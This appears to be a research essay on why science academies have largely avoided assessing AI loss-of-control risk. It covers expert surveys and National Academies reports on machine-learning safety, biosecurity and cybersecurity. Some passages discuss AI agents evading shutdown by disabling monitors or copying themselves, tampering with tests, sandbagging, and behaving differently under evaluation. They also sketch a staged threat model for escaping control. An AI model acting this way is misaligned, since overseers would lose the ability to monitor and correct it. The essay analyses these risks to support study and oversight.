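AI Impacts' *FAQ* partly answers Dietterich. It explains that the researchers used four different questions about extinction or similar outcomes, and that the medians were 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, so the result did not depend on one choice of words. But all four asked about catastrophe, so they cannot show whether raising the subject pushes people's estimates up. The answer format can also make an enormous difference. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of one in some number. An academy would be unwise to present a 5% median as a measurement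 of the risk.

Expertise in AI does not remove the problem either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI that anyone could check. Their forecasts also change quickly. In a 2022 survey, respondents gave a median date of 2060 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a 2023 survey, the median date was 2047.

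A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a different method and produced high estimates, but for a much broader class of harm. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. If AI development continued as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, and nearly as high a chance to cyberattacks and weapons.

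International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported this in July under a headline claiming that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. One in five was roughly the probability the experts estimated, not the share of experts who held that view. The study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died. An event that killed a million people would still leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive, so although the study is good evidence that specialists expect serious trouble from AI, it is poor evidence about extinction. Its participants also included people who work on policy and governance, and anyone willing to answer three rounds of questions on AI risk is probably more interested in the subject than most AI researchers.

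The experts considered present harms and future disasters together. They estimated that even if people took practical steps to reduce the risks, five of them would each still have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. An academy could use much the same list without choosing between the critics' concerns and Hinton's.

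A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found less interest in extinction. Among other things, the team asked respondents to name the one thing that worried them most. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the 2023 result because the two surveys asked different questions. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may well worry more about disinformation, which is happening already. The London survey is a good guide to researchers' priorities and helps explain why a committee of AI scientists might not think of extinction first, but it does not show that they would reject a paragraph about it.

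Researchers seem more willing to support slower development than to predict disaster. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten respondents to the London survey disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted, but these two results cannot show that, because opposing maximum speed is a milder position than wanting to slow down, and the November figure combines people who want a slower pace with people who want to stop. Respondents might favour slowing or stopping for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs or security.

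### Which sciences academy members come from

Most academy members are not AI researchers. The National Academy of Sciences divides its members into 31 disciplinary sections, one of which is computer and information sciences. The others range from mathematics to anthropology. AI safety has no section, so a specialist in it would normally have to be elected through computer science, competing with people who work on algorithms, databases and networks. Many leading American computer scientists belong instead to the National Academy of Engineering. The Royal Society also elects its Fellows from across the natural sciences, engineering and medicine.

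Academies also tend to elect people for discoveries that have proved important over many years. AI safety has been a sizeable field for only about a decade, so very few of its specialists can have such long records. Academies elected Hinton and Bengio for making neural networks work, and the two became prominent for warning about AI's risks later. However, a member's field does not reliably predict their opinion of those risks. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award with Bengio for the same line of research but reached opposite conclusions, and mathematicians are also on both sides.

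The shortage of specialists should affect the two institutions differently. Staff on a US committee could recruit AI safety researchers from outside the membership whenever a statement of task called for them. At the Royal Society, Fellows help choose the subjects as well as the experts, and if few of them follow the debate on loss of control closely, they may not propose a study of it. The shortage therefore better explains why the Society has not started work on extreme risk than why a US committee, once appointed, would avoid it.

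### A sentence both camps could sign

No committee that included both Christiano and Klainerman would agree on a probability of extinction, or that AI is an emergency. It would probably not adopt the 2023 statement either, since "global priority" ranks the risk above many others. But it could agree on something like this:

Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI systems, and current evidence cannot settle the question. But the possible harm is grave enough to justify research on measuring and preventing it, alongside work on the harms AI already causes.

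Klainerman objects to "sweeping predictions presented with unwarranted certainty", and this sentence makes no prediction. People who have warned of extreme risk would find it far too mild, but it doesn't contradict them. It also names the present harms that concern other critics. The most likely objection would be to "grave enough", since someone who thinks loss of control is practically impossible would not want to spend money on it, but that person could publish a dissent.

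The recommendation is modest, since the committee on AI and work has already endorsed alignment research. The proposed sentence adds the reason many AI researchers would give for such research, which is that people might otherwise lose control of the systems. Disagreement among scientists is a good explanation for why no academy has declared an emergency, but it does not explain why the American and British academies have not at least described the disagreement.

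## The US report on machine-learning safety and the funder behind it

The US academies have had at least one sponsor with a strong interest in extreme AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for funding work on the subject, paid for the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the consensus study that Kearney left out of the overview. Open Philanthropy's website lists the $309,441 grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". But the committee wrote about self-driving cars, medical robots and power grids, and declared the wider debate about AI safety out of scope. This suggests that sponsors' lack of interest is not the only reason academies have ignored extreme risk.

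### The task and the committee

The National Academies asked the committee to study the trustworthiness of machine learning, "especially very large or complex models", in safety-critical applications. Machine-learning software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A system is safety-critical if its failure could hurt people or damage property or the environment. The statement of task contains eight questions, mostly about how engineers should measure, test and improve the reliability of such systems. One question, about how monitoring could enable a system "or its human operators to take fail-safe action", comes fairly close to loss of control. The committee could publish findings and conclusions but no recommendations, so even if its members had been alarmed about advanced AI, they could not have advised the government what to do about it.

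Ten people finished the study. An eleventh, Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg, resigned in July 2024. The chair, George Pappas, heads the department of electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the National Academies. The rest came from seven other universities, IBM and Microsoft. Their fields included robotics, aerospace and machine learning, and none of them was known mainly for work on loss of control. Thomas Dietterich, the sceptic who had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey, may have discouraged his colleagues from discussing extinction, but he was only one of ten members and the committee deliberated in private.

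The committee also heard from people who worried about advanced AI. The National Academies name 15 experts who briefed it, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the committee's sponsor. The list gives only names and employers, so Muehlhauser may have talked about extinction or about more ordinary safety problems, such as car crashes. Still, the committee could have asked its sponsor about extreme risk, so it probably knew about the subject when it left it out.

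### Safety as engineers define it

The committee defined safety risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and its research agenda multiplies the two. On that measure, an accident that kills 1,000 people once in a thousand years carries the same risk as one that kills one person every year. A system is safe when its risk is below the "tolerable risk", the level that society accepts for that use, which is higher for a military aircraft than for an airliner.

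Machine learning is far less reliable than safety-critical systems usually have to be. A common requirement for such systems is no more than one error in a billion, but the best image-recognition program the committee cites mislabels 3% of the pictures in a standard test, which is 30 million times that rate. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Pappas describes this as a gap between what satisfies machine-learning researchers and what safety engineers expect. The committee doubted that better learning methods alone could close the gap. Engineers would have to build a safe system out of unreliable parts, for instance by adding radar to a car in case its cameras miss something.

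Unfamiliar conditions make the problem worse. Suppose a self-driving car encounters a kind of vehicle absent from its training data. Its vision system may mislabel the vehicle, because current methods are poor at recognising when an input is unlike the training data. The National Academies say the car should instead detect that the object is new, then slow down and leave more space around it. Engineers can later add the new case to the training data and retrain the system.

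As an example of what can go wrong, the National Academies committee describes a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. The committee also describes a drone trained by trial and error that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but lost easily to human pilots on a slightly altered track.

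Most of the report is about how to prevent such failures. Its first finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and will have to reconcile them. The committee also found that machine-learning components give little weight to rare events and cannot be relied on to perform consistently in all conditions. It found that regulators need new standards and tests. The research agenda identifies ten gaps, including the need for better training data, algorithms that still work when conditions change, ways to explain a system's outputs and measure its uncertainty, and tests of whole systems in realistic settings.

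### What applies to loss of control

Much of this applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. An agent that behaved well in training might behave differently when a company gives it access to unfamiliar systems, just as the drone failed on an unfamiliar track. The committee also identified a research gap on "shortcut learning", in which a program relies on a pattern that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. Similarly, an agent rewarded for passing software tests might learn to tamper with them, and its developers would then have trained it towards a goal they never intended.

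Researchers can prove mathematically that a neural network will stay within set limits only if the network is fairly small. The National Academies committee concluded that it is "not feasible to scale existing verification methods" to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. The committee also cites studies showing that people monitor robots less effectively as the tasks become more complex and the number of robots grows. This is a reason to doubt that a few employees could supervise thousands of AI agents.

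The committee also wanted manufacturers to show that a system is safe before deploying it widely, so that regulators would no longer have to rely on investigating accidents afterwards. This matters more for loss of control than for cars, because an investigation after an irreversible disaster would come too late.

Other parts of the engineering approach transfer badly to AI agents. A self-driving car that encounters something unfamiliar can slow down or stop, and its vision system doesn't interfere with the brakes. An AI agent that had learned to avoid being shut down might disable the program monitoring it or copy itself to another computer. The committee did consider deliberate interference, but by people, such as researchers who put stickers on stop signs to fool a car's software and users who "jailbreak" a chatbot by tricking it into ignoring its safety rules.

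Backup systems are also less reliable if one cause can defeat all of them. If three independent safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, they will fail together only once in a billion, which would meet the standard for safety-critical systems. But if an agent could switch off all three in the same way, they might fail together once in a thousand times, which is a million times too often. Radar is a good backup for a camera because darkness does not affect it. Finding safeguards that a very capable agent could not defeat together would be much harder.

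Finally, engineers need feedback. When a self-driving car predicts where a pedestrian will walk, the outcome is clear within seconds, and engineers can use it to correct the car's uncertainty estimates. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way. In principle, the committee's formula covers extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, a large number for any safety regulator. But the result depends almost entirely on the probability, and experts' estimates of it differ enormously. Engineers could still learn from small incidents in which agents evade their controls, much as aviation regulators learn from near misses.

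### Passing references to extreme risk

The committee judged that large language models were "not yet ready to be used in safety-critical applications". It added that their safety is hard to assess because there are no clear limits on where people will use them. It briefly discussed "safety alignment", which it said should prevent unintended or harmful actions, an aim close to that of researchers who worry about loss of control. But it treated alignment as a safeguard that users might get around, and did not consider what would follow if alignment failed in a very capable system.

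Extinction gets even less attention. In the chapter on regulation, the National Academies mention that "even existential risks" draw public attention to the possible harms of machine learning. A few pages later, they note that many people with a stake in AI want regulations to "target only extreme risks". They do not assess whether either group is right. None of the five findings in the summary or the ten research gaps is about extinction or loss of control.

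The National Academies explain the omission in a box in the summary. The committee limits "safety" to physical harm to people or property and places the broader subject of "AI safety" outside the study. It adds that this does not imply that the broader concerns "do not deserve urgent and serious consideration". Its examples of those concerns are trustworthiness, privacy, security, fairness, inequality and ethics, but not loss of control. The definition of safety does not by itself rule out loss of control, because an AI system that people could not stop might well cause physical harm. The committee excluded it by concentrating on machines such as cars and robots and setting aside software such as chatbots.

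### Who narrowed the question

The study narrowed in at least two stages. The grant belongs to a programme on the risks of advanced AI, but its stated purpose is research on "machine learning in safety-critical environments", so Open Philanthropy had accepted an engineering topic by the time it described the grant. The public documents do not show who suggested that topic. It could have been the foundation, the academies' staff, or the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, which oversaw the study. Judging from the academies' usual procedure, all three probably had to accept the final wording.

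The committee was responsible for much of the later narrowing. The preface explains that the committee "defined safety in the context of safety-critical systems" to answer its question. It also decided that cybersecurity and the role of human operators deserved separate studies. The statement of task did not mention physical machines or exclude chatbots, and the committee could easily have read the phrase "especially very large or complex models" as grounds for a chapter on language models that control other software. But "safety-critical" is an established engineering term for systems such as aircraft and reactors. The committee chose the conventional reading, and reviewers would have had good reason to object to a chapter on human extinction.

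Open Philanthropy may have been happy with this. Under the same heading, it also gave $5 million, about 16 times as much, to the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) explains the programme's premise that autonomous systems must be robust in unexpected situations and that people must monitor them for unsafe behaviour. A foundation worried about extinction could reasonably pay for such research in the hope that its methods would later help with more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy might also have thought that the academies would be more willing to take on an engineering study than one about extinction, though no public document confirms this.

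The report is therefore a weaker test of the influence of sponsors' framing than it first appears. Open Philanthropy's interest in extreme risk was not enough to get the subject into an academy report, but nobody asked the committee about it directly. The case does show that the wording of the task matters more than the sponsor's wider concerns, and that a committee can narrow a question further without pressure from the sponsor. A better test would be a statement of task that explicitly asked how people could lose control of AI systems and how likely that was. Earlier drafts of this report's statement of task, or the grant proposal, would show whether anybody had suggested such a question and, if so, who removed it.

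### Federal money and politics

Most academy studies have no private foundation funding them. Federal agencies have traditionally paid for most of the US academies' work. In 2025, the Trump administration cancelled many of the academies' contracts, and the academies laid off staff. This leaves them with less capacity for new studies of any kind, and they may also avoid subjects that could put their remaining contracts at risk.

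The administration's attitude to AI risk could add to that caution. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control, and an academy could present a study of loss of control as a contribution to that plan. A report that recommended slowing AI development would be much more likely to anger the administration.

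Politics cannot explain why the academies were already quiet before 2025. The committee on AI and work published its report in November 2024, under President Biden, whose administration had set up an AI Safety Institute. The National Academies' AI page lists 14 items from before 2025 and 17 from between March 2025 and April 2026. Apart from the 2022 perspective on human control, no title from either period concerns extinction or loss of control. The page is only a selection, but nothing on it suggests that the academies were covering extreme risk and then stopped. The Royal Society, which does not depend on American contracts, has said just as little.

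The machine-learning committee does not seem to have been frightened either. Its members suggested that a publicly funded, independent body should analyse the safety of machine-learning systems and publish the results, and they described the AI Safety Institute's work on standards as an important step. They kept both passages in a report published under an administration generally hostile to AI regulation. However, the report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, so most of the work was probably done before the change of government. The report is therefore weak evidence of which new studies the academies would now be willing to start.

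Political pressure could therefore help keep the academies quiet now, even though it did not make them quiet in the first place. The clearest evidence would be a proposal on loss of control that the academies were developing in 2024 and dropped in 2025, with minutes or emails showing that political risk was the reason. Testimony from staff that they had stopped proposing such studies would also count, as would drafts showing that officials had removed the subject from a statement of task. A cancelled contract would be weaker evidence, because the administration cancelled contracts on many subjects. A foundation could also test the explanation by offering to fund a study of loss of control. A grant of about $300,000 may be enough, since the report on machine-learning safety lists no sponsor except Open Philanthropy. If the academies refused, their reasons would be much more informative than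 their silence.

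## US reports on AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks

The US academies have assessed severe AI risks when they involved misuse and fell within an established field. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is a consensus study of whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic or pandemic. The committee had to judge this risk without a known case of such an attack. In 2026, three experts wrote a rapid consultation for the academies on AI and cyberattacks, apparently in about ten weeks.

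### A request from the president

The biology study began with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary of defense 120 days to hire the academies for a study that "assesses the ways in which AI can increase biosecurity risks" and recommends how to reduce them. Biden also asked for advice on training AI with the government's biological data, on using AI to defend against biological threats, and on any related concerns the secretary added. The request appears in a part of the order about people misusing AI to develop weapons, so Biden was asking about AI as a tool.

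According to the National Academies project page, the academies copied the first three parts of the request almost word for word into the statement of task. They dropped the open-ended fourth part and added a focus on threats that could spread from person to person and cause an epidemic or pandemic. The committee later thanked the Defense Department for its "guidance in forming the scope", so the sponsor had a say in these limits. In June 2024, Defense Department and White House officials told the committee they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks.

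The committee then chose to add smaller, local attacks and to exclude general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as a possible way of operating specialised biological software. It used no classified information and did not try to assess who might carry out an attack.

Excluding chatbots was a big restriction. Biden's order covered AI in general, and *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a post from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treats chatbots and biological design tools as separate sources of risk. A design tool might help an expert do something new, while a chatbot might help a less skilled person gather information and plan. The order also assigned the Department of Homeland Security a broader report on AI and weapons, which may have made the exclusion easier to justify.

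Twelve people finished the study. The co-chairs were Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. The others included computer scientists, a virologist at a government laboratory, biosecurity specialists, and employees of Microsoft and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who works on AI for drug discovery, resigned from the study in October 2024. Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University was the only one of the twelve who was an elected member of any of the three academies.

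None of the twelve committee members was known mainly for work on loss of control. But Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, was among the experts who spoke at the committee's first information-gathering meeting. Like the committee on machine-learning safety, this one had access to someone who worried about extreme risk, but its question gave members little reason to discuss it.

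### What the biological tools could and could not do

People worried about biological weapons long before AI, so the committee tried to estimate only what AI added to the danger, which it called "∆AI" (delta is the scientific symbol for change). Counting every possible biological attack as an AI risk would have exaggerated AI's contribution, because an attacker who could already obtain a dangerous natural pathogen would not need AI.

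The National Academies concluded that existing AI tools could already design toxins, but that the threat would probably be local because toxins do not spread from person to person. Existing tools might also predict some features related to how harmful a virus is, but a shortage of data and the complexity of biology limited their use for modifying viruses. No available tool could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It considered developments leading to this ability the most serious way AI could increase the risk of a pandemic.

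These conclusions were fairly reassuring. One committee member, writing in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project, described the truth about AI and biology as "neither so dire nor so utopian". The conclusions bear on the explanation based on fear for reputation, because an academy can study a frightening possibility without endorsing it, and may end up telling the public that the danger is smaller than they had heard. But the academies did not have to defend an alarming conclusion in this case, so it is a poor guide to how they would handle one.

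### Judging a harm that has not happened

The National Academies committee divided the path from an idea to a biological agent into stages and asked how much AI helped at each one. Bioengineers already describe their work as a repeating cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, usually starting with a period of collecting ideas. The committee judged that AI helped most with ideas and design, and that it could also help researchers learn from their data.

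AI made much less difference to building and testing, which take place in a physical laboratory. Automated laboratories could eventually change this, but at the time they were expensive, usually served a single purpose and needed a lot of human work. So even a large improvement in design would not automatically give an attacker a weapon. Defenders can also intervene at the physical stage, because companies that make genetic material to order can check what a customer is asking for.

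This method helps because it replaces one unanswerable question with several smaller ones. No AI-designed pandemic has occurred, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past cases. But biologists can test whether a program correctly predicts a property of a virus, and engineers can report how much human help an automated laboratory needs. A committee can then identify the stage that currently prevents the harm and explain what would have to change for the harm to become possible.

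For future risks, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government would choose warning signs in advance and reassess the risk when they appeared. The earliest sign would often be new data. AlphaFold, the AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on a public collection of about 200,000 known structures, so a comparable collection on viruses would suggest that new abilities might follow. In one National Academies example, if an AI model could reliably generate a new, working virus, officials should assess whether it might contribute to weapons development.

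A University of Virginia author praised this approach in *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The committee had reason to worry about such restrictions. Researchers trying to develop an mpox vaccine could not use a new version of AlphaFold for several weeks because its developers had blocked work on certain viruses.

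However, the committee gave only examples of warning signs and left the government to set the thresholds. It also gave no overall probability, so readers learn which developments to watch but not how worried to be now. This approach may have been the most honest one available, and it probably made agreement easier, since members could accept the same warning signs while privately expecting them to appear at very different times.

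### What has changed since 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. The academies published their report anyway on 14 March. They addressed its if-then recommendation partly to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed that June. Officials remained interested in the subject under the new administration. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a new policy on dangerous pathogen research also covers risks from AI.

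The technical findings have become outdated faster. The committee noted that language models were improving, but cited research showing that they "cannot reason well". AI's later results in mathematics show that this is no longer true.

The conclusion about new viruses also needs qualification. In September 2025, a team at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that it had used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. The team included Brian Hie, who had written the report's appendix on AI models. The team had started from a known virus, and viruses of this kind do not infect people, so the result is far from designing a virus that could cause a pandemic. But it is close enough to the committee's example of a warning sign that the government should have reassessed the risk.

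Other progress has been more gradual. In spring 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation that publishes regular reviews of AI and biology, described "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools. It also noted that AI agents that write software were making computational biology accessible to more people.

The chatbots the committee excluded have become a bigger part of the problem. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had bypassed biological safeguards on its models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not accuse them of intending harm. Still, the episode shows that a review of only specialised biological tools no longer covers enough of the AI that biologists use.

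A new National Academies project may fill that gap. *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* includes an international workshop and a consensus study, still in progress, and its statement of task explicitly covers large language models. The committee will examine plausible future trends, recommend ways to manage the risks, and advise developers on preventing misuse. The project focuses mainly on how to develop vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures against biological agents that might not exist yet. That emphasis fits its sponsor, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

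### The cybersecurity consultation

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) examined how AI was changing the balance between attackers and defenders of computer systems. The academies gave "growing interest" in AI's rapid advances as the reason for the work. The money came from a family's donation to a fund that lets the academies respond quickly to new problems, so no government agency had to commission it.

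The National Academies report seems to have taken just under ten weeks, although planning could have started earlier. Its reference list includes online sources accessed on 17 April 2026 and a newspaper article from 2 June. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) announced the report's publication on 24 June.

The three experts expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. An attacker needs to find only one weakness among everything a defender has to protect. AI can also speed up an attacker's work more easily, since finding a flaw and writing software to exploit it require little coordination, whereas defenders have to check alerts, consult colleagues and repair systems without disrupting them. Bliss said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker.

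The report said defenders could gain the advantage in the longer term by using AI to test and repair their systems continuously. It said limits on access to the best models would probably give defenders some time, but would not last. It also found that AI's hacking abilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure them, and that there was no widely accepted way to track the change.

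The paper describes autonomous AI agents that could probe many systems and change tactics "at machine speed", and warns that organisations without AI defences would face "autonomous, intelligent adversaries". It ends with "Acting responsibly, but acting, is the only viable path", which is forceful for a document that isn't allowed to give policy advice. Documents written in an urgent format are therefore not necessarily timid.

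But they did not consider what would happen if an AI system started an attack that no person wanted. In the statement of task, the National Academies gave AI three roles in cybersecurity: a tool for attackers, a tool for defenders and a target. An agent that broke into a network on its own initiative would fit none of these. The authors did explain that today's AI systems offer no clear guarantees about their behaviour, and that even experts cannot always predict what the systems will do. They also cited a paper on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. But they used the lack of guarantees mainly to explain why cyber risk is hard to measure.

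The omission looks more serious in hindsight, because a few weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks. The National Academies are also preparing a paper called *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*. Its page describes work on the vulnerabilities of AI systems and how to protect them, and there too the danger comes mainly from people attacking the AI.

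### Applying the method to loss of control

A committee could use the biology committee's method to study loss of control. It would first have to divide the path to disaster into stages, then ask what current systems could do at each stage and what prevented them from going further. One possible version looks like this:

| Stage | Question for the committee | Development that should prompt reassessment |
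|---|---|---|
| Unintended goal | Do AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not choose? | A model keeps pursuing such a goal after developers try to train it away |
| Ability | Could a system carry out a long, harmful plan? | Agents operate for weeks in realistic tests without human help |
| Access | Which computers, accounts and money could it use? | Companies let agents change their own permissions |
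| Evasion | Could it avoid monitoring and shutdown? | A model hides its actions from the programs that monitor it |
| Lasting harm | Could people regain control and repair the damage? | Essential services can no longer run without the system |

Researchers can investigate every row without agreeing on the probability of extinction. They could also find that one stage is a reliable barrier for now. For example, a system might often pursue the wrong goal in tests but be able to run only on computers that its developer could easily switch off.

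Cybersecurity already has some of the necessary tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a method for tracing how a source of risk leads to harm. The source can be an AI system's tendencies as well as its abilities. The researchers applied the method to nine models of cyber risk, using estimates from human experts and experimenting with AI systems that simulated experts. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that measuring a model's abilities reveals only part of the risk, because practical obstacles may keep attackers from using an ability and some abilities can cause far more harm than others.

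A committee would also have to be careful about combining the five stages, because they may not be independent, just as one cause can defeat several backup systems. Suppose that each stage has a 10% chance. Multiplying these would give an overall chance of one in 100,000. But if a system that passed the first stage then had a 50% chance of passing each of the others, the overall chance would be one in 160.

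The method would also fail in other ways. The biology committee separated a tool's capability from its user's intent, but with loss of control, the system's own tendencies are part of the hazard, and they are harder to test. A general AI model might behave differently during evaluation, which a protein-design program does not do. If it did, good behaviour in a test would be much weaker evidence of safety.

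A biological design is harmless until somebody makes it in a laboratory, but digital harm may require no equivalent step. The biology committee pointed out that AI can cause harm more directly in the digital world. An AI agent that already has access to computers could act at once, so officials would have less time to respond after seeing a warning sign.

Finally, biologists know the main steps of their own work, but nobody has watched a catastrophic loss of control from beginning to end, so the table could omit a route that matters. For example, people might hand over important decisions to AI so gradually that no system ever has to evade anything. A committee could reduce this problem by studying several routes and updating them after incidents, but it could not be sure its list was complete.

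### Evidence, expertise, sponsors and speed

The biology report is strong evidence that the academies will assess a possible catastrophe without a past one to study. In the introduction, the National Academies describe deliberate and accidental biological events as rare but "theoretically possible", with potentially catastrophic consequences, and say scientists and policymakers have a responsibility to prepare for them. However, the committee had a lot to build on, including decades of virology, the 2001 anthrax attacks and a 2018 academy framework for assessing biological threats. A weaker form of the evidentiary explanation is therefore still plausible, in which academies may be willing to extrapolate from a mature science but reluctant to assess a hazard whose science is still new.

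Staff recruited eleven of the twelve people on the biology committee from outside the academies' membership, so a study can go ahead even if few academy members are specialists. Expertise may still affect what a group notices. Security specialists are used to looking for an attacker, which could help explain why the cybersecurity report treated autonomous AI as a weapon that someone uses. But the statement of task encouraged the same view, so it is unclear from this case how much of it came from the specialists' training and how much from the task.

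The explanation that the academies' reports reflect how sponsors frame their questions has more support. A president asked explicitly about AI and biological attacks, and a committee following the academies' usual procedures answered him. Open Philanthropy paid for a study of an engineering question and got an engineering report. The two committees also worked in different fields, however, which may partly explain the difference.

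The scope of the cybersecurity consultation is harder to explain by sponsorship. The academies had flexible money and could respond to an urgent AI problem without a federal request, yet they defined that problem as attacks by people and attacks on AI. This weakens the claim that they have neglected loss of control only because no outsider paid them to study it, although one consultation cannot establish a general preference and cybersecurity was urgent in spring 2026.

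Slowness is not a good excuse either. The biology report appeared more than sixteen months after Biden's order, but only about nine months after the sponsor's briefing, and the cybersecurity report took a fraction of that time. A larger problem is that findings about AI can go out of date within months of publication. The if-then approach partly solves this, because a committee can say which new results should change its conclusions, but somebody has to keep checking for those results after the committee disbands.

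## The 2026 letter asking the Royal Society to declare an emergency

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians wrote to Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, asking the Society to declare publicly that the pace of AI development was an emergency. All 42 were Fellows or Foreign Members. President Biden, by contrast, had asked the US academies for a study of AI and biological weapons, which they produced. By early December, no public reply from Nurse had come to light.

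### Two letters in one week

Mathematicians were already alarmed about AI that month, but mostly about its effect on mathematics. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems the week before, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. According to Gowers (2026) in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the medallists' main argument was that large numbers of machine-made proofs could crowd out the understanding that mathematicians want from a proof. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

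In *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the Fellows wrote about what the pace of AI development could mean "for humanity and civilisation". Luckhurst (2026) recalls in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that AI executives had recently put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at 10%. The Fellows published their letter the day they sent it, and other mathematicians could add their support on a second page, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Times Higher Education counted almost 200 signatories by the following morning. By 19 November, according to Luckhurst, another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter.

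The letter drew 500 signatures, compared with 7,000 for the medallists' declaration. The medallists' names attracted attention worldwide, whereas a mathematician in Tokyo has little reason to care what the Royal Society declares. Mathematicians can also judge what AI is doing to mathematics much more easily than what it might do to everyone else, so some who signed only the declaration may have felt unqualified to sign the letter. The difference in signatures therefore does not mean that mathematicians care more about mathematics than about humanity.

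### The argument and the request

The signatories' evidence came from mathematics. In a passage that Luckhurst quotes, they wrote that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from roughly "the level of a strong student" to solving several open research problems. Kovalenko's *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* ("Mathematicians speak of an extraordinary threat from AI") (Коваленко, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rest. It is a Ukrainian summary of the Times Higher Education news story, so some of the emphasis may be the reporter's or Kovalenko's own.

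By this account, the signatories cited an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about 90 years. The signatories thought the best models already matched leading mathematicians in many branches of mathematics and might well overtake them fairly soon.

They thought that because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, people should expect rapid progress in hacking, controlling autonomous weapons, developing biological and chemical agents, and spreading disinformation. They concluded that warnings about these dangers were not exaggerated, and that if society waited until the danger was obvious to everyone, it would be too late to respond.

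The Fellows who signed the letter wanted the Society to recognise the emergency publicly and use its authority to convince the government and the media. Kovalenko notes that they proposed neither a plan for regulating AI nor a moratorium on large language models. A minister who received such a declaration would immediately want to know what to do about it. But the lack of a plan also made the request easier for the Society to grant, because it could declare an emergency without advocating particular policies.

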